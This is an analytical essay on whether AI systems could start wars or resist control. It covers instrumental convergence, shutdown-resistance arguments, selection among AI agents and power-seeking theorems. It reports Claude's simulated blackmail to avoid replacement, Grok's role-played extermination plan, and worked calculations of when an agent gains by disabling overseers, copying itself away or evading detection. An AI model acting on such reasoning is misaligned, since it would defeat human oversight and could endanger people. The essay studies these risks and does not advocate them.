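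Boudry is right about chess programs, but other systems may differ. A chess program chooses among legal moves, none of which affects its power cable. Its calculations don't include the cable, the person holding it or the possibility of being switched off. An agent working on a computer network can read a message announcing its shutdown, and some of the commands available to it may delay that shutdown.

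The length of the task matters too. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each hour that something will stop an agent for good. It will finish a two-hour job about 98% of the time, so preventing interruptions would gain it very little. But it will finish a 500-hour job less than 1% of the time, so preventing interruptions becomes one of the most useful things it could do. The same reasoning applies to any resource that might run out, such as money or computing time. A system that is good at finding ways to complete long tasks has more opportunity to discover that protecting itself or its resources would help, though it won't necessarily act on this.

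A chess game ends at checkmate, and any instrumental goals lapse because there is nothing left to pursue. An instruction such as "keep this strait open to shipping" has no natural end. If staying switched on helps an AI system with such a task, it will keep helping for as long as the task lasts. An observer might then be unable to tell the instrumental goal of staying on from a drive to survive.

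Boudry's answer is that designers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and are always subject to further instructions, and should not reward them for resisting shutdown. If designers can do this reliably, a long task in the real world need not produce resistance. But safety would then depend on careful design, because the machine's lack of desires would not be enough by itself. Boudry calls current agents a "hot mess" and warns against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

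### What a chatbot's denial is worth

On 14 September 2026 a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. According to PJ Media, it first answered that AIs like it have "no desire or plan to kill anyone". After the user told it to play devil's advocate and be very harsh, Grok produced a promise to exterminate humanity deliberately and, on request, a three-phase plan. The same month, a Cyprus Mail columnist printed ChatGPT's denial that it had desires, survival instincts, ambitions or a private agenda. He took this to mean that AI is not sentient and has no free will.

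Grok had instructions to argue the opposite of its first answer, so its second answer doesn't reveal a hidden wish or prove the first one false. A denial of desires is evidence that a machine has none only if a machine with desires would be less likely to give it than a machine without them. *AI and World Models* (2026) states a suspicion that developers have specifically trained most language models to give stock answers about their own nature. If a model would deny having desires 99 times out of 100 whether or not it had them, its denial isn't evidence either way.

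Dennett thought the best evidence of what a person wants was their "unextorted word", partly because people who keep their word acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot answering a columnist, because its answer doesn't commit it to anything.

Even if the denial is true, an AI could still be dangerous because of the goals it is assigned. ChatGPT's reply went on to describe a future AI with a powerful objective and wide access to computers, which might harm people because they were interfering with the objective, without hating anyone. The columnist's conclusion about free will does not follow either. On List's account, free will requires goal-directed agency, alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting action, and none of these depends on a felt want.

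Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be better to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it writes. In a conversation, investigators can only compare the first answer with more text. If a coding agent reports that it left a file alone but the server's log shows that it deleted the file, investigators at least have an action to explain.

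## The argument that AI will not start a war because it wants nothing

LeCun and Zador wrote about robots taking over the world in general. Applied to war, their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who attacks of their own accord acts from a drive, such as a drive to dominate or to survive.
2. In people and other animals, natural selection produced those drives.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
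4. Intelligence alone does not supply a drive.
5. Therefore, an AI system will not attack of its own accord.

The argument that an AI system has no drive to attack because it did not evolve holds only if nothing else, such as its training data or its designers' choices, gives it one. Engineers can produce a trait that evolved in animals, as they did when they gave aircraft wings.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

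In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't give it the urge to dominate. They think people confuse intelligence with that urge because our primate ancestors could use their intelligence to rise in the group.

LeCun and Zador take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

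The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Boudry quotes in Human Progress, also argues that no law requires intelligent agents to become ruthless conquerors. He jokes that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect.

These examples are good evidence that intelligence does not automatically bring a drive to dominate, but weaker evidence that it does not bring a drive to survive. A female elephant with no interest in rank will still defend her calf, and Boudry admits in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation too. Elephants, orangutans and women are also products of evolution, so they can't show what training does to a machine.

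LeCun later compared future AI systems to the staff of politicians and business leaders. He wrote on social media that staff are often smarter than their boss, but most have no desire to take the boss's place, and "we will design AI" to be like them. Unlike the argument about evolution, this one depends on how AI is designed. If designers have to make AI systems obedient, the lack of an evolutionary past is not enough to guarantee obedience.

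In an earlier essay for Human Progress, Boudry wrote that the crucial question about a powerful computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. Evolution gave people a shifting set of aims, such as status, sex, safety, food and friendship, because these tended to help our ancestors reproduce. Nearly all of these aims required staying alive. People also resist anyone who tries to replace their aims with others. Boudry sees no reason why a machine should share any of this, and he can imagine an intelligence that understands the world without striving for anything. The subtitle of his *What Does AI Want?* gives his answer as "nothing much".

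In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) agrees that people expect machines to rebel because they attribute human emotions and drives to them. But he points out that, in Darwin's theory, a living thing can survive without consciously wanting to. An unfeeling AI system that changed its own code to compete for resources could therefore develop a tendency to preserve itself. Cashmore's system is hypothetical, but his point shows that a machine could acquire drives without having desires.

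### Whether competition could breed the missing drives

Selection does not require genes or living things, so it could shape AI systems such as ChatGPT even though they did not evolve by competing for food over millions of years. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection: the members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three, because companies and armies will use many different systems, developers will build new versions from old ones, and users will copy whatever works best.

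Hendrycks expects this competition to favour harmful traits as well as useful ones. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better. An agent that has become awkward to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. No agent has to intend any of this. Hendrycks compares the process to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but the ant's behaviour helps flukes spread.

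A small calculation shows how the process could work. Suppose 10 of every 100 agents in use are hard to switch off. Each year, owners retire 10% of these agents and 30% of the others, and replace them with copies of the agents that remain. After one year, 12.5% of the agents are hard to switch off. After nine years, more than half are, although no owner or agent intended this.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will produce selfish machines. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeders also choose from a varied population whose offspring resemble their parents, and they have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles dog breeding because people decide which systems to build, copy and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4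 competing with other models in the wild.

If the owners in the calculation above notice the problem and retire half of the hard-to-stop agents each year, those agents make up only about 0.5% of the total after nine years.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that it will apply to AI in a sense broad enough to include dog breeding, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on what happens when nobody is doing the selecting.

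Hendrycks answers a version of this objection in an appendix. He argues that people formally in charge often can't choose freely because they have to keep up with competitors. A developer that selects for caution may lose to one that doesn't. By the time a bad trait becomes obvious, people may already depend too much on the systems that have it.

Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, thanks to regulation and, in aviation, to customers who wanted safe flights. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works. But they don't see why either difficulty would favour selfishness in particular.

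The comparison with aviation is less reassuring for war. Passengers, airlines and regulators all want planes not to crash. A defence ministry doesn't want its weapons to hit its own troops, but it buys them to harm other people, and its main competitor is an adversary it might have to fight. Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment rather than move too slowly is an example of the pressure Hendrycks describes.

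Hendrycks's conclusion also has a weakness, because he uses "selfish" very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it puts people out of work, even if it isn't aware of what a human is. Selfishness in this sense could harm people, but it is very different from a drive to attack them.

#### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). Boudry replied in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and later in *PNAS*. The two sides partly agree. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.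 In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes current methods of AI development as breeding, because people set the benchmarks and control the copying at each stage.

They disagree about how long that control will last. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, the biologists and Steels warn that any imperfect control over how AI systems reproduce will favour the systems that can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A barrier that stops 99% of unauthorised copies still lets the other 1% multiply.

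Boudry points to computer viruses and worms, which have spread among billions of machines since the 1980s without taking over the internet. But in a paper with Friederich, he describes most computer viruses as copying themselves without any source of variation. If so, their history offers some reassurance about programs that only copy themselves, but much less about programs that also change as they spread.

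#### An experiment with competing agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what selection does to language-model agents. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer.

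One market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another charged nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers copied the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, altered them and gave them to its replacement. The agents did not know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming to survive.

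Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, although that market did not reward wrong answers. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote shorter answers lasted longer, but they reasoned less and made more mistakes. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose, so the copying process alone does not explain the fall.

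The result shows that people who control selection can still get a trait they did not select for, because it comes with one they did. The researchers controlled all the copying, so these agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. The researchers expected shorter answers to be less accurate, and being bad at arithmetic is not aggression. But an army that chose its agents for speed might similarly end up with agents that check less carefully.

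Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI system aware of its situation might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. But they argue that the system would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish.

### Whether models learn human drives from human text

Training data is another possible source of drives. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who fight, lie and cling to power. A model might pick up these patterns without having evolved.

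Boudry responds to this worry in Human Progress by discussing a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. An executive planned to replace the agent, and the emails revealed that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry argues that Claude was continuing a story full of details that pointed towards blackmail, including colleagues who mourned the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He cites Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

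This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the model has a drive, because a drive should persist when the story changes. But Boudry also wrote that today's language models are completely indifferent to being shut down. In an exchange on the Human Progress newsletter, a reader objected that if models sometimes act to prevent a shutdown, they aren't always indifferent to it. Boudry conceded the point but asked whether the reader honestly believed that the model cared.

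Whether the model cares makes little difference to what it might do in a war. Boudry himself accepts that role-play can be equivalent to deception in its effects. A military crisis, with its rivals, threats and deadlines, resembles many stories and histories in a model's training data. If a model with access to weapons started playing the part of an aggressive commander, any attack it launched would be as deadly as if it had wanted war.

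### Whether an attacker needs a drive

Even if no AI system ever acquires a drive, from competition or from human text, the argument still depends on the claim that attackers act from drives, which is doubtful even for people. In Fearon's model, leaders fight because they prefer war to the settlement on offer, and Howard thought that reasoning about a rival's growing power had caused more wars than an aggressive nature had. Human leaders may well fear a rival's growth because they have a drive to survive, but Fearon's model assumes only that they rank outcomes, and a machine can get a ranking from its instructions.

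If we replace "drive" with "goal" in the argument, the conclusion that an AI system will not attack no longer follows. The claim that every attacker acts from a goal is more plausible than the same claim about drives, since even a homing missile has a goal. But a goal does not have to come from natural selection, because engineers gave the missile its goal. Intelligence alone still supplies no goal, but this is no longer reassuring when people can supply one. LeCun and Zador themselves say that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

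A defender of the argument could point to the words "of its own accord". A missile does not attack of its own accord, because somebody chose its target. The same is true of an AI agent that destroys a port because an officer ordered it to. But if the officer orders the agent only to keep a strait open to shipping, and it destroys the port because enemy boats are based there, then the agent chose the attack. It could do this without any drive to dominate or survive, because the officer supplied the goal.

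### Whether a machine with nothing to lose is more dangerous

*The danger of AI in war*, a 2024 article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, draws the opposite conclusion from AI's lack of a survival instinct. It argues that human leaders' desire to survive makes room for diplomacy, and that an AI system, which lacks this restraint, may be more likely to escalate. As evidence, it cites wargames in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used force, including nuclear weapons, more readily than people did.

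Fearon's model supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, A had a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 was better for both sides than war. Suppose A hands the decision to an AI system that gives no weight to A's losses. The system values war at 60 instead of 50, so only settlements between 60 and 70 remain. Peace is still possible, but bargaining now fails if the system puts A's chance of winning above 70%, whereas before the estimate had to be above 80%.

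But this calculation is about the losses A would suffer, not the destruction of the machine, and The Strategist's article treats the two as if they went together. Designers could build a system that made no effort to protect itself but gave great weight to every human death, or one that protected itself carefully and ignored casualties. The weight a system gives to human losses matters more for keeping the peace than whether it wants to survive.

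The wish to survive can also make war more likely. A leader who believes enemy missiles will arrive in fifteen minutes may fire first for fear that it will soon be too late. A machine with no interest in its own survival would not have that reason to hurry and could wait for another sensor to confirm the warning. It might still hurry if it were ordered to fire the country's missiles before an enemy could destroy them.

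The wargames may show that the models escalated, but they don't show that the models did so because they lacked a survival instinct. The models might have been imitating fiction or following badly written instructions. The Strategist notes that even developers often can't explain why an AI system makes a particular decision, which is a reason to be cautious about The Strategist's own explanation. Researchers could test that explanation by changing what the model stands to lose and checking whether it escalates less.

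### What the argument's supporters concede about weapons

If all four premises were true, people would have no reason to fear that a machine would go to war to rule them or to save itself. That would rule out the scenario of *The Terminator*, in which a defence computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. A war could still begin with a false report from a machine or with an attack that served an assigned goal.

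LeCun and Zador make this argument, but they also write that AI may lead to new modes of warfare, at worst a world war fought by robot armies. They worry too about failures in systems that lives depend on and about unforeseen risks. They consider all of these more serious than an accidental robot takeover.

Boudry and Friederich write that if a military kept selecting the most lethal AI systems, those systems would count as domesticated, because people would choose which ones to copy. But they would not be safe. Fighting dogs are also bred by people, and they sometimes attack their owners.

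Boudry and Pinker both concede that AI systems could develop the missing drives if they competed to survive without human supervision. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a military version of this, in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners build more of themselves. Boudry calls the idea reckless, and in Human Progress he writes that governments should probably ban self-replicating AI systems.

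An army could face a milder form of the problem without building anything like Domingos's factory. If it tested rival agents against each other in exercises and kept the winners, people would still control the copying, but they would be selecting for success in attack. They might not notice if the winners were also the agents least likely to stop when told to.

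## The argument that an assigned goal is enough

An agent that destroys a port because it has orders to keep a strait open attacks because the attack helps with its task. Many AI researchers worry about something more general. They think an agent might also use force to protect its ability to carry out a task, and that this could happen with almost any task. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

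1. People give AI agents goals.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids interference.
3. A capable agent will therefore pursue these things unless its designers prevent it.
4. In some situations, force is the best way to get them.
5. Therefore, an agent with a harmless goal and no desires may attack people, and a war could follow.

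Few people deny that an agent has to be running to finish its work, but people disagree about whether an agent would try to stay running for that reason, how far it would go, and how easily designers could stop it.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example is a robot that ranks outcomes by how much good chess it plays. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will rank shutdown near the bottom. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He later wrote, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), that very smart people still argued against this logic.

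*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects, much as Boudry does, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world, so it could interfere with its off switch.

Omohundro also expected AI systems to protect their goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on his site Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot resists anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He allowed for exceptions, such as a very poor system that might let a marketer pay it to change its goals if the alternative was shutdown. By the same reasoning, a system losing a fight might accept new goals as a condition of surrender.

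Omohundro credits another exception to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict could give itself a new goal of punishing anyone who harmed it, even when doing so left it worse off, and then let its opponents see the change. They would believe the threat because the agent would carry it out. The agent could therefore end up pursuing revenge without ever having been angry, because a reputation for revenge is useful.

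The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

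Bostrom agrees with much of what LeCun and Zador say about evolution. He warns against expecting human drives in a machine, and he thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He also dislikes Omohundro's use of the word "drive" for what this report calls an instrumental goal. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would call that a drive.

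Bostrom concedes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy keeps the same goal. An agent with rivals of similar power may find that the drawbacks of expanding outweigh the benefits, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change the argument. But he thinks that even an agent whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself.

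### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the Scientific American article online in September 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell argued that the robot will press the button even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

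Suppose the reward for delivering the coffee is 1 and the probability that the person switches the robot off first is 0.05. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it disables the person and loses no reward for doing so, its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the person for a gain of 0.05.

Designers could subtract a penalty, *c*, whenever the robot disables anyone. Disabling the person is then worth 1 − *c*, which is less than 0.95 only if *c* exceeds 0.05. In general, the penalty must be greater than the reward multiplied by the probability of shutdown.

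| Reward for the task | Probability of shutdown | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 |

A penalty of 10 would be 200 times the required amount when the reward is 1, but far too small when the reward is 1,000. The required penalty also grows as shutdown becomes more likely, because the robot has the most to gain from disabling people when they have become alarmed and decided to stop it.

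The designer of a coffee robot can set the penalty for hurting someone so high that no cup of coffee is worth it, but this doesn't work for a weapon, which has to hurt people to serve its purpose. The weapon's designer has to distinguish the harms the commander wants from all others, including harm to the commander's own side, and has to get this right before the fighting starts.

### The 2019 debate

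LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. He gave five reasons not to worry.

He began by pointing out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of tasks that end. But Bostrom had already noted that an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on counting them forever, acquiring more resources for each new check, if checking carried no penalty. A small penalty for each count would solve this. Suppose the task is worth 1 and another count would raise the agent's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%. That count is worth only 0.0009, so any larger penalty would make the agent stop. But a penalty doesn't help with a mission that has no end, such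 as guarding a border.

LeCun also thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective of a very powerful machine. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, because the standard approach in AI assumes the designer knows the right objective and can fix it in advance. His example was social media software that maximised clicks.

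LeCun said that any objective that turned out badly could be changed, and that only incompetent designers would leave out a way to do this. Societies correct people and companies with laws, and he expected machines to be easier to correct because engineers can alter their objectives directly. He noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. A capable agent may also have a reason to resist the correction, according to Omohundro's argument.

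Facebook could correct its mistake over several years because nothing irreversible happened in the first hour. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher who took part in the debate, said that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react. This seriously weakens LeCun's reply if the mistake is an attack on another country.

He next argued that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This is reassuring about a machine that tries to rule the world, but less so about one that starts a war, because an attacker doesn't have to survive to do that. The police caught Princip on the spot, but his assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand still led to the First World War.

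Finally, LeCun proposed building a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the dangerous one. He expected it to win if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell joked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defensive machines would carry weapons and could have the wrong objectives too.

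#### Zador's objection

Zador asked why killing people should be the robot's best option. People might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore these dangers would have many other ways to protect its off switch, such as putting a force field around it. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer anyone would naturally choose.

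Russell replied that pressing the button is the best option in the case he had described. He added that one outcome he was trying to avoid was a robot that stopped anyone from ever switching it off.

Zador's objection depends heavily on the situation, as the coffee robot example shows. Suppose that disabling the person carries a risk *r* that other people will retaliate and stop the robot. Disabling the person is then worth 1 − *r* and leaving them alone is worth 0.95, so the robot does better to attack only if *r* is below 0.05. Deterrence can therefore work on a machine that feels no fear, as long as retaliation would make it fail at its task. But if there is a 90% chance that the person will switch the robot off, leaving them alone is worth only 0.10, and the robot does better to attack even at a 50% risk of retaliation.

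Bengio suggested that the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not, because the remaining 0.1% could be a catastrophe. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

Late in the debate, LeCun argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said systems were trained in advance, then carried out their tasks and could not depart from what they had learned. That was a reasonable description in 2019, but by 2026 agents that had not been instructed to attack anything had gained access to Hugging Face's infrastructure.

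#### Designing a robot that accepts shutdown

Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they learn something when a person tries to stop them. Suppose the robot believes that the person will switch it off only if carrying on would cause harm worth −100, perhaps because a child is standing in its path. If it leaves the person alone, its expected reward is still 0.95. If it disables the person, it has a 95% chance of earning 1 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average of −4.05, so it now does better to leave the person alone.

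The result changes if the robot has little trust in the person's judgment. If it believes that 999 out of 1,000 such shutdowns would be mistakes, disabling the person is worth about 0.995, so the robot again has a reason to do it. This would be a particular problem for military agents, because an enemy might forge an order to stop, and designers would have to teach the agents to doubt some orders.

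Boudry proposes a blunter rule in Human Progress, under which any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming sets the machine's reward to zero. The coffee robot would then get nothing for disabling the person and 0.95 for leaving them alone. But if people have to detect the resistance before they can apply the rule, the robot's expected reward is higher if it resists whenever their chance of catching it is below 5%. They would also have to decide what counts as resistance. Pressing the button clearly does, but an agent quietly copying its files to another computer might not.

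### The power-seeking theorems

LeCun also claimed in the debate that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do, and offered orangutans as evidence. Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University who was then trying to prove instrumental convergence, later responded that orangutans show only that some intelligent minds don't seek power. He thought the participants should have asked how likely seeking power was to be the best policy, given a particular environment and a range of possible goals.

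Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered that question for simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses from a finite number of actions, which lead to other states with known probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward over time.

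They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one final state has an expected reward of 1/2. If it can choose the better of two, the expected reward is 2/3, and if it can choose the best of three, 3/4. Having more options makes an agent more powerful in this sense, even before anyone knows its goal.

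Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about which final state it reaches. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on, even though it gets no reward for survival itself.

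Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, plus others, most reward functions favour the action with more options. Many environments in which people can shut an agent down or destroy it have this structure.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers agents that behave optimally, which neither people nor trained language models do. Turner and colleagues say they expect later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. The agent must also care about the future, because one that considers only its next reward has no reason to keep its options open. And "most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, but designers don't choose rewards at random. A designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can pick one of the six assignments that favour shutdown.

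Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds another limit to the argument, because it shows that gaining power can be a detour on the way to a goal. In one small environment it describes, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the other is optimal for two thirds.

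#### What the critics say

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accuses supporters of the argument of moving between three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that neither Turner's theorem nor the less formal arguments establish the strongest claim.

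He uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent might have several goals too. Showing that power is useful to it isn't enough to show that it would seek power, since its other goals may matter more.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will sometimes learn the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, started to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks these examples involve very simple systems and fall far short of a catastrophe. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this,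 it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan when a person points it out, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after thousands of steps on its own, when nobody has raised the moral question. The harm may also be harder to recognise than in Russell's example. An agent that jams an adversary's radar to protect a convoy may not recognise that the adversary could take this for the start of an attack.

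The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to criticise instrumental convergence. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his view, randomly picked desires will bias an agent towards some choices but won't guarantee any of them. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of convergence that doesn't depend on picking goals at random, but concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction. In the coffee robot example, a penalty of 0.06 is enough to outweigh the robot's incentive to disable the person.

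*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is often little help in predicting behaviour, because in many situations no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others. The idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

These criticisms weaken predictions that AI will take over the world more than they weaken the claim that it could start a war. An agent doesn't have to seek control of humanity to sink a ship, and in a tense crisis one sunken ship might be enough to start a war. The argument about war also doesn't require that almost every goal leads to power-seeking. An army knows which goal it is giving its agent and can ask whether that goal might lead to an attack.

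### From avoiding shutdown to starting a war

Even if an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, several other things have to be true before it would start a war:

- It has access to force. The agent must control weapons, be able to damage important networks, or be able to get someone else to attack.
- It has a long-term goal. If its task ends in ten minutes, it gains little from a plan that takes weeks.
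- It has no cheaper means. Fighting is costly and risky, so copying itself, hiding or persuading someone would usually be a better way to keep working.
- Human control fails. Nobody notices the plan in time, or the people who notice it can't stop it.

The lack of a better alternative to war is the hardest condition to meet if an agent is only protecting itself. Suppose its task is worth 1,000 and there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down, so its expected reward is 950. Copying itself to another server would remove that risk and reduce its reward by 1, leaving 999. Attacking the people who control it would also remove the risk, but with a 30% chance that the agent is destroyed, its expected reward would be 700. The agent would therefore copy itself, which would be worrying but would not be a war.

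It is different when force is part of the job. If an agent has orders to protect a convoy and already controls missiles, firing them may be the quickest and most reliable way to carry out those orders, even if the agent has no goal of preserving itself.

If, for illustration, each of the four conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, all four would hold in one case out of 10,000. But an army that gives an armed agent an open-ended mission has deliberately supplied two of them, access to force and a long-term goal. The other two would both hold in one case out of 100. This is why a military agent can be much more dangerous than an office assistant built on the same model.

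Even then, the attack would lead to war only if people responded with force, and the other side's leaders might hold back if they believed the attack was a mistake.

### Goldstein on war between AI systems and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers a different kind of war, between AI systems and humanity. He applies Fearon's bargaining model to future systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason about what an opponent will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. When the two sides are closer in power, fighting would hurt both, so each would have a reason to make a deal.

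Goldstein expects such deals to fail unusually often, partly because the two sides would disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, might not affect machines. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile. People who felt certain of winning might then demand more than the AI systems were willing to concede, like side A in the earlier example once it overestimated its chances.

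AI systems would also probably keep getting stronger, so people couldn't trust them to honour an agreement once they were powerful enough to demand better terms. Goldstein thinks an off switch would be especially hard to bargain over, because agreeing to one would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and he sees no obvious compromise.

In this part of Goldstein's argument, humanity has a reason to attack early because it expects to fall behind. The AI systems would benefit from waiting, unless they expected people to attack and decided to attack first. People could therefore rationally start a war even if the AI systems had no plan to attack.

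Goldstein also worries that such a war would be hard to limit. Schelling pointed out that enemies often respect limits they have never discussed, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits work best when each side can hurt the other in the same way. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own, and the systems' data centres might stand inside human cities.

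He illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. With no history of shared limits, neither side might be that confident.

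#### Objections to Goldstein's argument

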